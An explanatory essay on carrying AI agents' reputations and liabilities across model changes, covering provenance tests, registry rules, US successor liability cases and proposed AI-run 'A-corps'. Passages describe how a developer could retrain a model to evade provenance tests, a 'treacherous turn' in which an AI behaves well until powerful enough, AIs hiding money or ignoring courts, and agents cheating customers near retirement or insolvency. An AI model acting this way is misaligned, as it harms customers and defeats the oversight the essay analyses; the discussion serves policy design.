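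In March 2026, the coding company Cursor released its model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot AI. A user found Kimi's name in a label the software exposed, and Cursor then confirmed the connection. It said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model. Kimi was well regarded, so a developer's silence about an ancestor doesn't always mean the ancestor had a bad reputation.

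A model-provenance test looks for evidence that one model descends from another by comparing their answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and several unrelated models, then counts how often each of the others matches the parent. Suppose the unrelated models match the parent on 450 to 520 of 1,000 prompts, and the suspected child matches on 620. Such a count typically varies by about 16 by chance, so the child is probably a descendant.

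Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried this approach on more than 600 models. Their test found 80 to 90 per cent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it marked as descendants were descendants. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents.

When descendants are rare, a larger share of the test's flags are wrong. If half of the pairs in the benchmarks were related, the figures imply that the test wrongly flags about 7 per cent of unrelated models. Suppose a registry tests 1,000 new agents for descent from a model with a bad record, and 20 are descendants. The test would find about 17 of them and also flag about 68 unrelated agents, so only about one flag in five would be correct. The test is accurate enough to choose which agents to investigate, as GAO did with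 trucking firms, but not to attach a bad record automatically.

Further training weakens the test because it changes some of the answers. If the child's agreement with the parent fell from 620 prompts to 510, the child would look like any unrelated model. A developer hiding an ancestor could run a published test itself and keep training until the model appeared unrelated. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, assumes the provider may know the general method but not the particular prompts. A registry would therefore have to keep its prompts secret and replace them often, since the provider sees each one when the tester uses it.

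*Stemma* also needs the parent's probabilities for each possible next word. For a closed model, usually only the developer has these in full, and outsiders can't query the model at all once the developer retires it. To recognise descendants later, a registry would have to record the parent's answers while the parent was still in service.

Even a perfect test would identify the model, not the operator. Two rival delivery agents built on the same model would look related, while a thief who moved to a different model would look new. To trace thefts that the operator ordered, a registry needs the kind of ownership evidence that FMCSA collects.

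### Five heirs to one record

Software can have several true successors at once. Suppose ParcelDesk has 1,000 good reviews, and its operator copies it into five agents for different regions, each of which claims all 1,000 reviews. A registry could deal with this fork of the record in three ways.

The table shows how much evidence each rule would give shops. It uses the earlier formula for how many new jobs an old record is worth, with a failure rate of 1 per cent and a typical difference of one percentage point between versions.

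| Rule | Reviews for each heir | Worth in new jobs, for each heir | Worth in new jobs, all heirs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1,000 | 90 | 450 |
| Division | 200 | 66 | 331 |
| One named heir | 1,000 for one, none for the others | 90 for one, none for the others | 90 |

Full copying makes sense as prediction, because five copies of the same software should behave alike. But it also lets the operator keep one heir honest, preserving its 90 of future business, while stealing 60 with each of the other four. The operator would gain 240 and lose four names, which cost almost nothing to make and which it could replace the next day.

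A registry could stop this by counting every complaint against all five heirs. If each heir had as much business as ParcelDesk has now, stealing with all five would bring in 300, 250 more than honest work, and put 450 at risk. But if the operator had sold one of the heirs, its new owner would suffer for thefts by strangers. So a complaint against one agent should count only against agents under the same control.

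Dividing ParcelDesk's reviews among its heirs only partly prevents the operator from creating trust out of nothing. Two hundred good reviews are nearly as convincing as 1,000, so the five heirs together still have more than three times as much evidence behind them as ParcelDesk did. To keep the total evidence constant, the registry would have to count each heir's share as only 18 new jobs.

Division also gives the operator a reason to choose which heirs get the complaints. Suppose ParcelDesk also has 10 complaints. If the operator can assign all of them to one heir and then close it, the other four will have no complaints on their records. To prevent this, the registry would have to give each heir two of the complaints, and serious ones, such as a proven theft, should go to every heir in full.

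Naming one heir keeps the record in one place. ERC-8004 already works roughly this way, because each token has a single owner. The other four agents have to start as newcomers, which puts an honest operator expanding into new regions at a disadvantage. The rule also gives a thief or a bribed employee more reason to misuse the key, because the signature that names the heir is worth as much as the whole record.

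If the operator had a bad record, it could exploit this rule by naming an empty agent as the heir, letting that agent inherit the complaints, and continuing the business through the other four, which would look like newcomers. A safer rule would pass the good reviews to one named heir and the proven misconduct to every successor that the same operator controls. Applying it would again require knowing who the operator is.

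An operator can also merge records. Suppose ParcelDesk has failed on 300 of its 1,000 jobs, and its operator buys an agent that has failed on 50 of 5,000. If the registry combines the two records, ParcelDesk's failure rate falls from 30 per cent to 5.8 per cent, although the same people still run the business. A registry could allow the merger but show each record separately, with its dates and operator, so shops could see which jobs ParcelDesk itself had done.

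## Law: when a successor answers for its predecessor

A registry that records who controls an agent can link an old theft to the agent's new name. That warns future customers, but the shops that lost money need someone to sue to get it back. US law has faced the same problem with factories and other businesses that change hands. Its successor liability rules determine when a business that takes over another must pay for harm the earlier one caused.

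### The buyer normally starts clean

There are two common ways to buy a business. The buyer can purchase the company's shares, in which case the company remains the same legal person and keeps its debts. Or it can purchase the company's assets, such as its machines, name and customer list, and leave the company and its debts with the seller. The buyer of assets does not normally take on the seller's liabilities. The California Supreme Court's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977) explains that this makes it easier for businesses to change hands, and lists four exceptions:

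- **Agreed assumption:** The buyer agrees, openly or by implication, to take on the liabilities.
- **De facto merger:** The sale amounts to a merger. For example, the buyer pays in its own shares, which the seller passes to its shareholders as it closes.
- **Mere continuation:** The buyer is the old company in a new form. California courts look for shared officers, directors or shareholders, or for a price that left too little to pay the seller's creditors.
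- **Fraudulent transfer:** The purpose of the sale is to escape the seller's debts.

Suppose ParcelDesk's operator owes shops 60 for stolen money, forms a new company and sells it ParcelDesk for 1. The last two exceptions would probably both apply. US regulators use a similar test against trucking firms that reopen under new names. If the operator instead sells ParcelDesk to a stranger for 100, no exception applies, but the shops can still sue the operator, which now has 100 to pay them. They may have trouble collecting if the operator gives that money to its shareholders and closes.

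### The ladder case

On 24 March 1969, Herbert Ray fell from a ladder in a laundry room at the University of California, Los Angeles. The ladder's maker, Alad Corporation, had sold its factory, stock, name and goodwill in July 1968 for more than $207,000 and dissolved within two months. The buyer formed a new company, also called Alad Corporation, which made ladders to the same designs with the same workers and sales staff. Customers saw no sign that the owner had changed.

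None of the four exceptions applied, because the buyer had paid a fair price and the two companies had no shareholders or managers in common. Ray could not realistically recover from the old company either, because it had paid its known debts and given the rest to its shareholders. The law did not require a closing company to set money aside for accidents that had not happened yet.

The court let Ray's claim against the new company go ahead. Under its product-line rule, a company that buys a manufacturing business and continues its line of products can be liable for defects in units the seller made. The court gave three reasons. The sale and dissolution had left Ray with no remedy against the original maker. The new company could estimate the risk and spread the cost among buyers of new ladders. It was also profiting from the old company's goodwill, and responsibility for such claims came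 with that goodwill.

The last reason fits inherited reputation well. Someone who buys ParcelDesk and shows new shops its 5,000 good bookings, but refuses to pay for its old failures, benefits from its record without bearing the burden.

The rule concerns strict liability, however, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), the trial court held that the rule covers no other kind of claim. An agent that books deliveries may count as a service rather than a product, and a theft that its operator ordered is not a product defect. Courts have also rarely used the rule against a successor. Stanley (1998), a lawyer at Reed Smith, described a ruling that year as only the second of its kind in California in more than twenty years.

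By Cupp and Frost's count in *Successor Liability for Defective Products*, 19 states kept to the four exceptions in mid-2006 and 12 went further. Six of the 12 used the product-line rule, five used a related rule called continuity of enterprise, and one used both. Under continuity of enterprise, liability depends on whether the business as a whole carried on, including its managers, staff and premises, even if its owners changed.

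The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, supports the traditional four exceptions. The Utah Supreme Court followed it in *Tabor v. The Metal Ware Corp* (2007). The Tabors had bought a food dehydrator without knowing about a recall over its faulty heating element. Another company then bought the product line under a contract that excluded product liability, and in 1998 a fire destroyed the Tabors' house. The court held that the acquiring company was not liable for the seller's defect, but that an acquirer can be liable for its own failure to warn.

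This duty arises if the buyer services the old products, or has a similar relationship with their users that could bring it business, and a reasonable company would give a warning. The buyer must have reason to know of a substantial risk and be able to identify and reach people who are probably unaware of it. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort. A company that buys ParcelDesk could message every shop in a few minutes. If it learned that the old version had exposed the shops' courier passwords, it would have little excuse for not warning them, at least where a court treated the agent as a product.

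Federal courts go further in employment cases. In *Golden State Bottling Co., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1973), the labour board had ordered the owner of a soft drink business to reinstate a dismissed driver with back pay, and the business was then sold. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a buyer who continues a business and knows of such a wrong can be required to remedy it. In *Teed v. Thomas & Betts Power Solutions, L.L.C* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held the buyer of a firm's assets responsible for a $500,000 overtime settlement, even though the sale contract had excluded all liabilities. If courts extended this approach to agents, a public list of complaints would make it hard for a buyer to deny knowing about them.

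### How the cost returns to the seller

A buyer who expects to pay for harm a business has already caused will offer less for it, so the seller bears the cost of successor liability in advance, even though the rule seems to punish an innocent buyer. The law firm Goodwin Procter (2013) tells buyers that taking on liabilities should reduce the price.

Suppose ParcelDesk is worth 100 to a buyer, and shops will later bring claims of 30 over its past bookings. The operator plans to sell, keep the money and dissolve. If the buyer does not inherit the claims, the operator gets 100 and the shops lose 30. If the buyer inherits them, it pays 70 for ParcelDesk and 30 to the shops, so the operator in effect pays for the harm.

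The operator then has a reason to prevent harm, even if it is about to retire. Suppose better checks would cost 10 and reduce future claims from 30 to 5. Without successor liability, the operator sells for 100 either way and does not pay for the checks. With successor liability, the checks raise the price from 70 to 95, so the operator gains 15 after paying for them. According to Cupp and Frost, the Alaska Supreme Court relied on this argument in 2001 when it adopted the continuity of enterprise rule in a case about a defective rifle.

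The price of a clean name gives a similar incentive, but only if customers discover misconduct before the sale. Successor liability gives the buyer a reason to look for harm that customers have not noticed, because the buyer will have to pay for it.

This works only if the buyer can tell careful sellers from careless ones. If half the sellers face claims of 5 and the other half face claims of 30, and buyers cannot tell them apart, every seller gets 82.5. A careful operator then gets no return on the 10 it spent. The buyer can ask the seller for an indemnity, a promise to repay any claims. But a promise from a company that is about to dissolve is worth little, so it is safer to hold back part of the price until most claims would have come in.

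Buyers do not always protect themselves. The Illinois State Bar Association (2013) reports that the buyer in *Teed* had not tried to reduce the price.

### Objections to relying on the price

Cupp and Frost discuss two critics, law professors Richard Epstein and Marie Reilly, who argue that buyers cannot price harm that nobody can foresee. Epstein's examples include asbestos and lead paint, and Reilly adds that nobody can insure against an unknowable risk. A sponsor of a bill in the Alaska Legislature (2003) also objected that sellers would get less than fair value if buyers had to allow for unknown liabilities.

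Cupp and Frost reply that most courts hold manufacturers liable only for dangers they knew or should have known about, given what experts in the field could discover. They also point out that many courts and experts now think the asbestos industry knew of the danger well before it stopped selling the material.

This is a good answer for an agent's ordinary failures, since any operator can foresee misread addresses and instructions planted on web pages. But a buyer may still have little idea of the total size of the claims, because one faulty update can affect every shop on the same day.

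Epstein also expects some owners to avoid liability by selling a business in pieces and then liquidating it. Suppose ParcelDesk's code and customer list would sell for 40 separately. The whole business sells for 100 minus the expected claims, so the operator makes more by breaking it up once those claims exceed 60. Successor liability would then fail for the agents that had done the most harm.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Cupp and Frost say there seems to be no sign that the product-line rule has caused serious problems for businesses in California, New Jersey or the other states that use it. But a sale that never takes place is hard to observe, and rulings against successors in California were so rare that many sellers may have ignored the risk.

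An operator that closes ParcelDesk without selling it leaves no successor to sue. The Utah court mentions a proposal for a law that would keep a dissolving company's assets available for future claims. Cupp and Frost doubt that individual states would pass effective laws of this kind, because companies could move to a state without one.

A lower sale price also does little to deter a seller that is already insolvent. According to Weber, Makris and Parachini's *7th Circuit Holds Successor Liable for FLSA Claims*, a receiver controlled the firm's assets in *Teed*, and the auction proceeds went to a bank. A lower price would have cost the bank, not the managers who had failed to pay for overtime. Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Decision Gives Support To Protecting Buyers In Bankruptcy Sales* notes that the court saw this as a possible reason to protect buyers in bankruptcy sales, because the discount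 could in effect put the workers' claims ahead of the lender's.

A buyer with few assets causes a different problem. Suppose the expected claims of 30 come from a 10 per cent chance of claims of 300. A wealthy buyer would have to pay them in full, so it bids 70. A new company that owns only ParcelDesk, worth 100, can lose no more than that, so it subtracts only 10 and bids 90. The buyer least able to pay therefore wins the auction, and if the claims arrive, the shops recover at most a third of their losses.

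### Four changes to an agent

These rules matter for only some of the changes that can happen to ParcelDesk.

| What changes | Who answers for earlier harm | Is successor liability needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the same operator | The operator, as before | No |
| The signing key, with the same operator | The operator, as before | No |
| The agent's owner, through a sale of assets | Normally the seller | Yes, if the shops want to sue the buyer |
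| The developer's owner | The developer, if the buyer bought its shares. Normally the seller, if the buyer bought only assets | Only if the buyer bought assets |

Suppose ParcelDesk misdirects 60 of a shop's money in May. The operator installs a new model in June and a new key in July. In August the shop sues the operator, which is still the same company that ran ParcelDesk in May. The operator cannot escape the claim by changing the model, just as a courier firm cannot escape a claim over a crash by replacing the van. If the model was defective, the shop may also have a claim against the developer, and retiring the model does not end that claim. The shop should keep the signed messages and the old public key as evidence of who signed the booking.

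In a **sale of the agent**, ParcelDesk's ERC-8004 ratings follow its token to the buyer, but liability for the bookings behind those ratings normally stays with the seller. A shop that sees one unbroken record may not realise that it would have to sue the seller, which no longer runs the agent and may no longer exist. Before a large booking, a shop could ask the new owner to agree in writing to accept responsibility for old claims, which would bring the sale under the first exception.

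In a **sale of the developer**, if the buyer takes the shares, the company still owes everything it owed before. The buyer can normally lose only what it paid, but old claims reduce the value of its purchase. If the buyer takes only the models, brand and staff, it normally leaves the old claims behind. A buyer that went on selling the same model under the same name would be in much the same position as the new Alad, but a court would have to treat the model as a product before applying the same rule.

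### Companies run by AIs

In all four cases, the law holds a person or company responsible, and the model has nothing of its own to lose. Arbel and colleagues want to change this with "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, companies that people own and AIs run. They distinguish two kinds of identity the law would need. Thin identity links each action of an AI to a human who can be held responsible. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units that penalties can deter. They think thin identity alone is not enough, because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

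An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would name its human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could make them pay personally if they left the A-corp with too little money or used it for fraud.

When someone sets up an A-corp, an AI manager receives its private key. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as letting one copy of a model only inspect a network's settings and another spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check each signature and its limits against the registry. Any action with a valid signature would legally be the A-corp's, and the A-corp could not argue that one of its AIs had exceeded its instructions.

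Like an ordinary company, an A-corp would continue to exist after every part of it had been replaced. If ParcelDesk were an A-corp, its savings, contracts and debts would pass from one model to the next without a sale. Successor liability would matter only if the A-corp sold its business.

The savings are meant to influence the AIs themselves. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that takes the A-corp's money sets those goals back. Managers would therefore have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. If a manager gave full control to an AI with competing goals, each would try to spend the money first, and the A-corp would soon run out. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those that avoid this.

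They do not think AI users would adopt the system widely enough by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its registration, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They propose that the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to use an A-corp, and businesses to check the agents' credentials.

One objection is that an A-corp, by helping an AI gather resources, might hasten a "treacherous turn", in which the AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. Arbel and colleagues answer that the resources would at least be visible to legal authorities and open to confiscation. They add that as an AI's lawful gains grew, it would have less to gain by breaking the law, and that other A-corps that benefited from trade would have reason to help stop it. They accept that this would not solve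 the whole problem.

The answer assumes that what an AI can gain lawfully grows faster than what it could seize. But in the registry model of Gatta and colleagues, as a business grows, the temptation to cheat can grow faster than the reward for honesty. Confiscation is also least useful against an AI that can hide its money or ignore a court, which is the kind of AI the objection concerns.

### Do lasting assets remove the last period?

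Suppose ParcelDesk is an A-corp with savings of 100 and future business worth 90, and a court would take everything if it discovered a theft. Stealing would bring in an extra 50 but put 190 at risk, so about a 26 per cent chance of discovery would deter it, compared with about 56 per cent without the savings. A model about to retire would be deterred just as much if it cared about what the A-corp could do afterwards. Arbel and colleagues expect competition between A-corps to favour such models, but accept that some copies may also care about their own survival.

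The savings lose this effect when the A-corp falls into debt. If old bookings led to claims of 150, ParcelDesk would have only 40 of its 190 left after paying them. Stealing would then be worth more than honesty even if the theft were certain to be discovered, as long as the AIs could spend the money before a court took it. The same would be true of any debt above 140. ParcelDesk would therefore reach its last period as it approached insolvency, whichever model was running it.

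A last period at insolvency is still better than one at every change of model, because insolvency usually has no published date. But the A-corp's managers, like an operator about to close, would probably see it coming before their customers did.

The human owner can also close the A-corp while it is solvent, and Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might first take all its assets as dividends. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, but the AIs could rely on this only as long as the owner wanted to keep the A-corp going. An owner who emptied the A-corp to avoid a known debt could face a claim for fraudulent transfer. If the claims had not arisen yet, the owner might be able to take the money lawfully, as the first Alad's shareholders did.

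Lawmakers could require each A-corp to keep a reserve that neither its owner nor its AIs could withdraw until some time after its last job. The reserve would work like the deposit that keeps an operator honest when it is closing down, but the company would still have no money left for claims made after the reserve was released.
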